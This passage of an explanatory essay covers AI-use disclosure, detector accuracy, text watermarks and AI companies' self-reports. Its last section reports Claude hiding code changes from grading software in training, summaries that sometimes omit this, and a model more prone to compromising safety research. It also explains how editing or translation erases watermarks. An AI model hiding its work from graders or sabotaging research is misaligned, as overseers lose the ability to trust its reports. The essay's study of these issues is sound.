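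| 2. "An AI model drafted the chapter of results." | Which part to read with care | Long and colleagues' "edited" and "generated" labels; Nakano and colleagues' percentages |
| 3. "An AI model drafted the chapter of results, and our staff reviewed it." | That somebody looked at it, though perhaps only briefly | Schilke and Reimann's statement that a person had reviewed the output |
| 4. "An AI model drafted the chapter of results from the laboratory's records. Our water engineer, Ana Reyes, compared every figure with those records on 3 March. The director of public health, Tom Hale, is responsible for the report. Please send corrections to his office." | What the draft was based on, who checked it and how, and whom to hold responsible | Detailed notes on news articles, which had no named checker |

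Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of short and long disclosures in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*. They gave 40 people news articles in three sessions and excluded six who had overlooked a disclosure. In the first session, the remaining 34 read four articles without disclosures. In the next two, 16 saw a one-line note and 18 saw a detailed one that listed the AI tool's tasks, the review by human editors and an address for reporting errors.

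After each session, participants decided whether to subscribe to the fictional news outlet. Half chose to subscribe when articles had no disclosure, compared with 44% after the one-line notes and 28% after the detailed ones. Trust in lifestyle articles fell from 9.9 to 9.2 out of 15 with the detailed notes, but not with the one-line notes. Trust in political articles hardly changed. Yet 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed notes.

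Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour short notes, but the evidence is thin. The groups were tiny, and the session without disclosure always came first, when participants were fresh. The notes also differed in content as well as length. For lightly edited articles, the short one said only that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process", while the long one mentioned structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. Readers may have trusted the outlet less after the long note because they learned of more AI use. If so, the short note preserved trust by leaving out information that disclosure is meant to provide.

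Researchers have compared wordings similar to the first three with no disclosure. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that the third would still reduce trust in the city somewhat, but they don't show whether it does better than the second. None of these experiments tested the main features of the fourth, a named checker and a statement of what that person compared with what. Those features might help, because in the news experiment that Harvard summarises, adding a list of sources to the article offset the loss of trust caused by the label. These studies also don't follow readers for months, so it is unknown whether a city that always uses the fourth wording would regain the trust it loses at first.

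Until someone runs those tests, the city should use the fourth wording, because it gives parents facts they can check and people they can question. Because this wording is long, the city can put one line at the top, "AI drafted the results chapter; see who checked it", with a link to the rest. Fifteen participants in Prajod and colleagues' study suggested designs like this, including eight of the 11 who preferred the short note.

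The city must also be able to prove each statement in the disclosure. If Reyes checked only half the figures, the city should say which half. Deloitte named an AI tool in its revised report for the Australian government, but not the tools it blamed for the errors. If a detailed disclosure turns out to be wrong, the city can be blamed both for the mistake in the report and for vouching for a check that nobody made.

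## Telling whether an undisclosed document was written by AI

If the city had published its report on lead in drinking water without a disclosure, a parent who suspected that AI wrote it would have had only the text to go on. Researchers can estimate fairly well how much of a large collection of texts a model wrote. Judging a single document is much harder, and an estimate for the whole collection doesn't help much with that.

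### Estimating the share of AI text in a collection

Language models use some words more often than people do. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to measure AI writing in four collections from January 2022 to September 2024: 687,241 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, 537,413 corporate press releases, 304 million job postings and 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams.

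Researchers started with texts from before ChatGPT and counted how often each word occurs, which gives a human word distribution, P. They then had a model reduce such texts to bullet points and expand the points back into full prose. Word counts from the results give an AI distribution, Q. If a model wrote a share α of a newer collection, the words in that collection should follow the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ. The estimated share is the α that fits best.

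With a single word, this takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose "pivotal" occurs in 2% of human sentences and 12% of AI sentences, and in 4% of the sentences in this year's press releases. Then α is (4 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2), or 20%. Other words will give slightly different answers, so the method chooses the α that makes all the observed sentences together most probable. It maximises

Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

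where the sum runs over every sentence x, and P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of its words in human and AI text.

To check the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and AI texts in known proportions, from 0 to 25% AI. The estimates were always too high, but by no more than 3.3 percentage points. For press releases from the distributor Newswire that contained no AI text, the method estimated 2.3%.

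By September 2024 the estimate was 23.8% for Newswire, 16.5% for the larger distributor PR Newswire and 13.7% for the UN. If the method overestimated these as it did the test mixtures, the true figures were nearer 21% for Newswire and 11% for the UN. But the method can miss AI text that people have heavily edited, so Liang and colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound.

These figures are out of date because they come from the period when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the usual models. Measured growth in AI use had levelled off by 2024, but Liang and colleagues could not tell whether this was because most willing users had already adopted AI or because text from newer models had become harder to recognise.

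### More recent estimates

On the web as a whole, growth has sped up since then. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from a public web archive and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024, and by 8.1 points a year from January 2025.

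The closest figure in their study to a current estimate for corporate text is the 29.5% share for .com addresses. The share for .gov, the domain of American public bodies, was only 5.8%. The .com figure isn't directly comparable with Liang and colleagues' estimate for press releases, because many .com sites don't belong to companies, and a page counts even if a model only edited it. Other evidence on corporate writing is anecdotal. Fortune (2026) reported that Barron's had found the construction "it's not X, it's Y", which experts associate with AI, in 208 corporate documents in 2025.

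AI use seems to vary a lot between government offices. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) ran the commercial detector Pangram on about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. Pangram flagged almost nothing from 2021. In documents from early 2026, it flagged an average of 5% of the text in the American ones and 7% in the Chinese ones. The share was 13% at China's internet regulator, but Pangram found no sign of AI in White House science office releases or in AI-related documents from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. Pangram partly funded the study, and some samples were tiny, including only five White House releases from 2026.

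Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, searched 146,239 press releases from members of the US Congress for em dashes with no spaces around them, which AI models use freely and American press style avoids. They appeared in about 13% of releases from 2021 to 2023 and in 24.8% in 2025. Use also rose in offices that were present throughout, so newly elected members don't explain the whole rise.

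However, the study failed a test that Czuma had set in advance. Every release starts with a place name and a dash, and the software failed to remove a dash near the start of about 5% of releases, above the 2% limit. Czuma therefore calls the result exploratory. Staff turnover after the 2024 election could also have contributed to the result.

The highest estimate is for biomedical research, where Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated that 89% of papers in December 2025 showed signs of AI help. They avoided generating AI text for comparison because the estimate would then depend on the model and prompt used. Two earlier studies that used generated text estimated 35% and 18% for the same set of computer science abstracts.

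Holzwarth and colleagues instead extended each word's pre-ChatGPT trend forward. On that trend, "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The extra 17 points must come from the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word. So a model must have worked on at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of all abstracts, and on more if it sometimes left the word out. Repeating this with large groups of words raises the minimum, and they take the highest reliable value as their estimate.

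The 89% figure counts any paper in which a model was used for any part of the text. Among 255-word passages from the methods sections, the share was 32%. The estimate also assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, although some people may have picked up words from models. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, recounts that other authors suddenly stopped using several telltale words in spring 2024, after researchers had publicised them.

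Gray's own estimate for 2024 was just over 10% of papers across all fields, based on a surplus of a few marker words. Holzwarth and colleagues put the share of biomedical papers that year at 52%. The difference in subject may explain part of this gap, but Gray's method of counting surplus words can only give a minimum. Any figure for AI writing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what it counts and how.

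None of these estimates can show whether a particular document was written by AI. If models wrote 24% of the sentences in a set of press releases, they may have written all of about a quarter of the releases, or about a quarter of each one. Signs that help estimate AI use across many documents are weak evidence about a single document. In 2025, 24.8% of congressional releases contained a long dash, but more than half that number, about 13% of all releases, would have contained one if people's habits hadn't changed.

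### What detectors do and how often they are wrong

People usually check a single document with an AI-text detector. One such detector, Pangram, is trained on labelled examples to distinguish human from AI writing. It splits a long document into passages, classifies each one and reports the share classed as AI. Other detectors, such as the free program Binoculars, measure how predictable the wording is to a language model.

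AI detector results are easy to misread. A result of "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that a model wrote the text, the probability that the author used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing (Schnell, 2026, *Who Wrote This?*). Even researchers mix up these meanings. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2025) describes Pangram's top category both as an AI probability above 0.90 and as more than 90% AI content.

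AI detectors used to be poor. Schnell recalls a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The rate fell to 11.6% after the researchers had a model enrich the essays' vocabulary, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors.

The best commercial detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online, and it flagged two. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Pangram 4.1 had a false-positive rate of 0.00% and caught 96.7% of documents that were entirely AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent models. However, a detector that wrongly flags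 1% of human texts would make no mistakes on a sample of 200 about one time in eight.

These rates don't carry over to other detectors. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and found Pangram the most accurate, while Originality.ai was more likely to flag human text. A free model from Pangram's developer did far worse than the paid one. Visokay and colleagues set it to flag 1% of human text, but it flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 old pages, or 7.9%. Its false alarms clustered on particular websites, probably because something in a site's template triggered them. Official documents also reuse templates, so a detector's error on one of an agency's notices may recur on all of them.

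Texts that a person and a model wrote together are the hardest to judge. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram on abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but it flagged 64% of them after a model had lightly edited them. It flagged 80% of lightly edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025. A flag on a council report may therefore mean only that an engineer used a model to correct her grammar.

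Many detectors also have a "mixed" label for such texts, and it is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI", but false alarms became much more common when the paper also counted "mixed" as AI use.

Detectors miss AI text too. In the study of abstracts, Pangram missed more than 96% of the AI versions after software designed to disguise AI writing had altered them. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), the detector flagged only 40% of papers whose authors had acknowledged using AI, though many of those authors may have used it for very little of the text.

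A detector doesn't help identify fabricated sources. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the documentation for the detector Pangram 4.1 says that it isn't meant for reference lists or AI translations, and warns that it can make errors when extracting text from PDFs. Many official reports are PDFs with long reference lists.

### Why a flag means less when AI text is rare

If a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the chance that a flagged text is AI-written also depends on how common AI writing is among the documents being checked.

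If a detector flags 90% of AI-written texts and 1% of human ones, the chance that a flag is right depends on how many of the texts are AI-written. When 2,000 of 10,000 texts are AI-written, the detector flags 1,800 of them and 80 of the 8,000 human texts, so 96% of the flagged texts are AI-written. When only 100 of the 10,000 are AI-written, it flags 90 of them and 99 of the 9,900 human texts. Only 48% of the flagged texts are then AI-written, so a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

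The table shows the same calculation for other false-alarm rates, with the detection rate kept at 90%. Visokay and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of about 8% for the free Pangram model on old web pages and about 0.01% for Pangram 4.

| Share of texts that are AI-written | 8% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 74% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| One in 100 | 10% | 48% | 99% |

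A very low false-alarm rate largely solves the problem, if it holds for the kind of document being checked. Li and Yu's study of financial analysts shows why this condition matters. They ran Pangram on 32,516 reports from analysts at 19 brokerage firms, issued in 2023 and 2024. It found AI text in 105 of them, or 0.3%. It classed 29 as fully AI-generated and 33 as mainly human with some AI content.

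They chose Pangram because an earlier evaluation had found that it could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. But with so few flags, even that limit isn't strict enough. If Pangram wrongly flagged 0.3% of human-written reports, it would produce about 98 flags even if no analyst had used AI. If the rate was 0.01%, as it was on the old web pages, only about three of the 105 flags would be mistakes. Running the same detector on analysts' reports from before ChatGPT would show which rate is closer to the true one. Without such a test, it would be unfair to tell an analyst's client that a model wrote a flagged report.

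The same check would help with the company risk sections that Redigolo and Marcarini studied.

### How a text watermark works

With a watermark, nobody has to guess from style, because the developer puts a signal in the text as the model writes it. EU law now requires developers to mark AI output in this or a similar way. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

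When a model writes "The weather today was cold and", it might continue with "grey" or "overcast", and normally a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, a secret key and the previous few words determine it instead. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the key.

A simplified version goes like this:

1. The key and the last few words assign each possible next word a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin.
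2. The model draws two candidates for the next word, each according to its usual probabilities.
3. If one candidate has a 1 and the other a 0, the one with the 1 wins. Otherwise, the choice between them is random.

Averaged over all keys, the watermark doesn't change how likely each word is. But the chosen words have a 1 more often than a 0. If the two candidates are different words, the chosen one has a 1 three times out of four, because it has a 0 only when both candidates do. If they are the same word, the choice makes no difference, and the word has a 1 half the time.

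To test a text, the developer uses the key to work out the number for each word and counts the 1s. Text written without the key should have about half. For a text of T words with G ones, the test statistic is

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T / 2)

which measures how far the count is above half, in standard deviations. Suppose the two candidates differ 40% of the time. The expected share of 1s is then 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%, and z comes to 0.2 × √T.

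| Length of text | Expected z | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1.4 | 1 in 13 |
| 200 words | 2.8 | 1 in 430 |
| 400 words | 4.0 | 1 in 32,000 |

The published method runs several rounds of this contest for each word, so it needs less text than the table suggests, but short texts are still a problem. Uuk reports that the EU code's drafters discussed a threshold for very short texts with the main developers and set it at 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 150 words. Many boil-water notices are shorter than that.

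Texts full of facts carry a weaker watermark, because the model has less choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. If the two candidates differ only 10% of the time, the simplified version needs 6,400 words to reach a z of 4, instead of the earlier 400. A list of streets or a table of benefit rates may carry almost no watermark.

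Editing weakens the mark quickly, because each word's number depends on the words before it. Suppose the key uses the previous four words, and an editor changes one word in ten at random. A word keeps its original number only if it and the four before it are all unchanged, which happens 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. The expected z for 400 words falls from 4.0 to about 2.4, a score that about one in 110 unmarked texts would reach.

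A complete rewrite removes the mark, and so does translation by a person or by a tool without a watermark. If Claude translates a document, the translation carries Claude's mark even when a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word. Proofreading leaves a much weaker mark. If Claude corrects 12 words in a 400-word letter, only those 12 can carry a signal, and the expected z is about 0.1.

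### Anthropic's plan for marking Claude's text

In August 2026 Anthropic said that its new models would watermark their text everywhere it offers them, because it had no lasting way to limit the watermark to the EU. It would add the watermark to older models over the following months. Images and some other files would instead carry signed metadata recording that Claude made or processed them. Neither the watermark nor the metadata identifies the user or the organisation.

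By December the watermark covered Anthropic's current models and several older ones, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Some of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control word choice.

Anyone can check a file for the metadata note, but a parent who suspects that AI wrote a council report can't yet test its text for a watermark. This is because Anthropic has opened its watermark detector only to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some companies that must check their own output.

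Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up, format or translate a human draft could give it an AI watermark. This is a real risk with translation and heavy rewriting. Anthropic concedes that the watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Light corrections will usually leave a watermark too faint to detect.

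A missing watermark is only weak evidence that a document was written without AI. Another company's model may have written the text, which can't be detected with the key to Claude's watermark. The text may also be too short or too heavily edited for the watermark to be detected, or it may have been written before the watermark was introduced.

### What to do with a positive result

Before relying on a flag, a reader can do three things to make it more informative:

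- Remove the reference list, tables and standard wording, and test only continuous prose of at least a few hundred words.
- Run the same detector on similar documents that the organisation published before 2022. If it flags those too, it is probably reacting to the house style.
- Try a second detector of a different kind. Visokay and colleagues found that the free Pangram model and Binoculars made their false accusations independently of each other, so it is unusual for both to flag the same human text. Two products from one developer are more likely to share mistakes.

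Even after these checks, a detector's flag justifies asking the issuer about AI use, but not accusing them of it. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who recount the case, say nobody has reached a conclusion. Drafts and notes might settle the dispute where the detector can't, but only the author has them.

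An organisation holds the same kind of evidence about its own documents. A reader can ask it which parts a model wrote or edited, what records the model worked from, and who checked the result against those records. Whoever answers should consult the staff who did the work, because the chief constable in Birmingham sincerely but wrongly denied that his force had used AI.

A detector's flag doesn't show that a document's content is false. A detector would rightly flag a recall notice drafted by a model, even if an engineer had checked every date in it. The Birmingham police report would probably have passed a detector despite its invented match. If the issuer can't say who checked a flagged document, the reader has good reason to look up its sources, which will show far more about its accuracy than another detector would.

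## How AI companies write about their own systems

Looking up the sources helps much less when an AI company reports on its own models, because most of the sources are the company's own tests. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. In a risk report, a company considers its models together, including some it hasn't released, and judges how likely they are to contribute to a catastrophe.

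People outside AI companies base decisions on these documents. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so in April 2026 Anthropic offered it only to a limited set of partners, for defensive work. Those partners had to decide whether to give the model access to their code, and officials had to judge whether the restrictions were enough. Anyone without access to the model had to rely almost entirely on what Anthropic published.

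Some models are used only inside the company that built them, such as "Model 2" in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi worked through the 186-page document and found many of its claims about training hard to evaluate as an outsider. If a company uses its best model to draft such a report, the model may be describing itself.

### Do the companies say that AI wrote them?

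AI companies face little legal pressure to disclose that they used AI to draft documents about their own systems. The EU rule doesn't require an AI label on a system card that experts have properly reviewed, and US securities law has no general rule about AI drafting.

The introduction to the Mythos Preview card explains how Anthropic trained and tested the model and how it decided on the release, but not who or what wrote the card. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, mentions no statement about AI drafting from any of the three. Whether models help to write OpenAI's and Google's cards remains an open question. Polished prose or a corrected typo would not settle it, since people produce both.

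Anthropic discloses that Claude reviewed its *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the draft with access to internal Slack messages, documents and code. It took 24 minutes and began by stating its conflict of interest, since the report assesses Mythos 5.

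thezvi notes that the review found a real weakness in the report's argument, since a company that knows which tests it will use may end up shaping its models to pass them. The review also suggested that the public version leaves something out entirely. Even so, a company's review of its own report cannot replace an independent audit.

AI also produces some of the evidence in these documents, even when people write the text. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes a test of political even-handedness that gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing points of view. Another Claude model graded the answers, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% when accessed directly. For a test of honesty, an AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions. AI grading is a sensible way to assess more answers than people have time to read. But if the grader has the same slant as the tested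 model, it will miss that slant and the score will be too high.

### What the change logs show

Anthropic published the Mythos Preview card on 7 April and corrected it the next day. According to the card's change log, the company fixed typos in two model names and renamed its internal version of a capability index, which readers could have confused with the public one. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report.

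The remaining correction removed a quotation that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos Preview but that came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The quotation appeared in a chapter meant to convey the new model's character, so it was evidence about the wrong model. Readers of the card had no transcript to check the quotation against, whereas viewers of OpenAI's GPT-5 charts could see for themselves that the bars were wrong.

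Anthropic made a more important correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the same model, three days after publishing it. Anthropic clarified that it had red-teamed (deliberately attacked to find weaknesses) one key component of its system for monitoring training, not the full system. It also narrowed a passage about future dangers to problems like those already found in Mythos Preview. The first version could have made readers too confident on both points.

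Anthropic made these corrections quickly and in public. But the logs don't show the old wording beside the new, so someone who read the first version needs a saved copy to tell exactly what was corrected. They also give no cause for the errors. None of the errors is evidence that a model wrote the text, since a researcher with a dozen transcripts open can easily mix up two quotations.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, found an error in Anthropic's February risk report. In the report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. One response to a survey question was missing, and Anthropic's summary counted it as negative (METR, 2026). METR also objected to the size of the survey, and a single answer matters more when few people take part.

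METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reader who had accepted the conclusion because of the report's survey would have been right partly by luck.

### Claude's error in Anthropic's own court case

The clearest known case of Claude introducing an error into one of Anthropic's official documents comes from a lawsuit, where the other side had a reason to check for mistakes. Universal Music Group, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over its use of song lyrics. By spring 2025, the two sides were arguing about how many of Claude's conversations Anthropic should hand over as a sample. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, gave the court a written declaration about the statistics, with a footnote citing an article in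 *The American Statistician*, a real journal.

At a hearing on 13 May, the publishers' lawyer told Judge Susan van Keulen that the article did not exist. He had asked the journal and one of the supposed authors. Van Keulen treated the allegation as very serious and ordered Anthropic to respond.

Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, explained two days later that its lawyers had found a real article as extra support for Chen's testimony. One of them had given Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the correct journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The firm's manual check missed these mistakes, as well as wording errors that Claude had introduced into other citations.

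On 23 May the judge struck out the paragraph that relied on the article. She said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration.

The firm's defence was better than Deloitte's, because the article existed and the lawyers explained the mistake within days. But the footnote had the correct link, so anyone who clicked on it and compared the titles would have caught the error. Responsibility was also divided. Chen's credibility suffered because Chen gave the testimony, but a lawyer had added the source and Claude had garbled the citation.

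A system card has no opposing lawyer. If the same footnote had appeared on page 180 of one, it might still be there.

### A disputed account of AI misconduct

Readers can also lose trust in a document without finding an error. One research paper described an AI system going rogue, and some readers thought a model had written that part. Someone at Pangram ran the paper through the company's detector, which classed most of it as human-written and the rogue-AI account as AI-written. A critic called such detectors unreliable and showed Pangram's result for a short passage they had written by hand. Another reader said the account had seemed AI-written to them before they heard about the detector.

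None of this shows whether the AI system misbehaved. The researchers might have asked a model to write up a real incident from their notes, or the model might have added drama that wasn't in the notes. Readers' doubts still did damage, because readers of an account of misconduct have to trust that the researchers saw what they describe. Nobody else was there, and the incident may never happen again in the same way.

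System cards contain many stories about what a system did. Time-stamped logs of the system's actions would be much better evidence for these stories than any argument about prose style. Logs would support a story even if a model wrote every sentence of it, but a detector result saying that a human wrote the text would not. Developers should therefore give outside reviewers the logs.

### What outside reviewers found

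Simula studied the card that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It did not test the models. Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on the company's internal testing software or proprietary methods, and others on settings that customers can't use or very large computing budgets.

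OpenAI and Google have similar practices. Anthropic gave more information than either about how its models compare with others and about contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data. However, it had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

Simula's sharper criticism is of how the card presents bad results. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula says the card reports this, but quietly and under a reassuring headline. It found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A sevenfold rise could be from 1% to 7% or from 0.1% to 0.7%, so the figure alone doesn't show how alarming the change is. But a reader who stops at the headline won't learn of the rise. Every sentence can be true, so checking each one against the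 data wouldn't fix this.

METR's reviews had more access, but the terms varied. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted report about Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally represented its evidence clearly. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own evaluation. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what was already known about earlier models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions.

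In November, METR checked the August report's section on automated research against a private version and other internal data. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold.

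Anthropic's public report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added a central estimate of just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Yet the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

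Anthropic's figure of 1.97 is below two, and the company believed the true value was probably lower, but nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The public wording presented a borderline result as a clear "not yet" at the one threshold that mattered for policy. Nothing suggests that a model softened the wording here, and people have always been able to do that without AI.

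METR could compare the two versions, but the public can't. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is a fair concern, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. For the redacted evidence, readers still have to rely on trust, but trusting METR is an improvement on having to trust Anthropic.

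### Whether a model should draft the next report

Models can do parts of this work that people can't. For almost a year, a setting meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for outside contractors who helped train and test its models. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in that period, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, The Next Web reported. The contractors' traffic came to about 133 million exchanges, which would take one person more than four years to read at one exchange a second.

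A model could also make reports more consistent, for example by checking every quotation against its transcript. This check would probably have caught the words wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview. A model could also save time, and these reports go out of date quickly. The August report covers the situation up to 15 July, and METR's review of its research section appeared 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had released at least four newer models. Faster drafting would shorten only part of this delay, because outside reviewers would still need time to read and ask questions.

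A company that reports on its own product has a conflict of interest, even if people write the whole report. If the company's model writes it, the model may also leave out its own faults. Anthropic has measured a similar risk. In some training exercises, Claude hid changes to code from the software that graded its work. Anthropic later gave Claude records of these sessions and asked for a summary, without asking directly about the hidden changes. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time. That is a good score, but at that rate about 38 in a thousand summaries would omit the hidden changes, the most important fact to include in a safety report.

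People can also be slow to notice what a model has left undone. The August report describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that make a model misbehave. Claude improved known methods but would not invent new ones. According to thezvi, staff discovered this only three days later, when someone read its notebook. thezvi reasonably doubts that Claude was wrong to refuse. But anyone who had written up the experiment before reading the notebook would have described work that Claude had not done.

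Even without a motive to mislead, a model that drafts from the company's logs can't report what the logs lack. The setting that switched off the contractors' filters also switched off the logging of flagged messages, so the logs alone would not have revealed the problem. A second Claude model that checks the draft may miss the same things as the first.

The risk differs from one part of a report to another, and so do the safeguards.

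| Part of the report | What a model may do | What protects the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Tables of test scores | Fill them in from the results files | Separate software recalculates every figure |
| Quotations and incidents | Find them and copy them out | A person opens each transcript, and outside reviewers can see the logs |
| Judgement of the overall risk | Raise objections after staff have written it | An outside reviewer compares the public and private versions |
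| An outside reviewer's findings | Nothing | The reviewer publishes its own text |

Comparing the public and private versions deserves the most effort, because it exposed the gap between "not yet by a factor of 2" and "plausible we do exceed". The comparison works whether a person or a model wrote the sentence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report, but thezvi notes that it had not requested one for the August report. Such reviews should happen automatically, without anyone having to request them.

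An AI company that wants a second model's opinion on a draft should use a model from a different developer. Sending a confidential draft to a competitor would be unwise, but the company could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers. Staff would then know to check the points on which the two models' comments differ, and someone who can stop the report should resolve those differences.

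Developers should also state which sections a model drafted and who checked them. Anthropic already names the model that reviewed its August report, so adding these details would take one more sentence.
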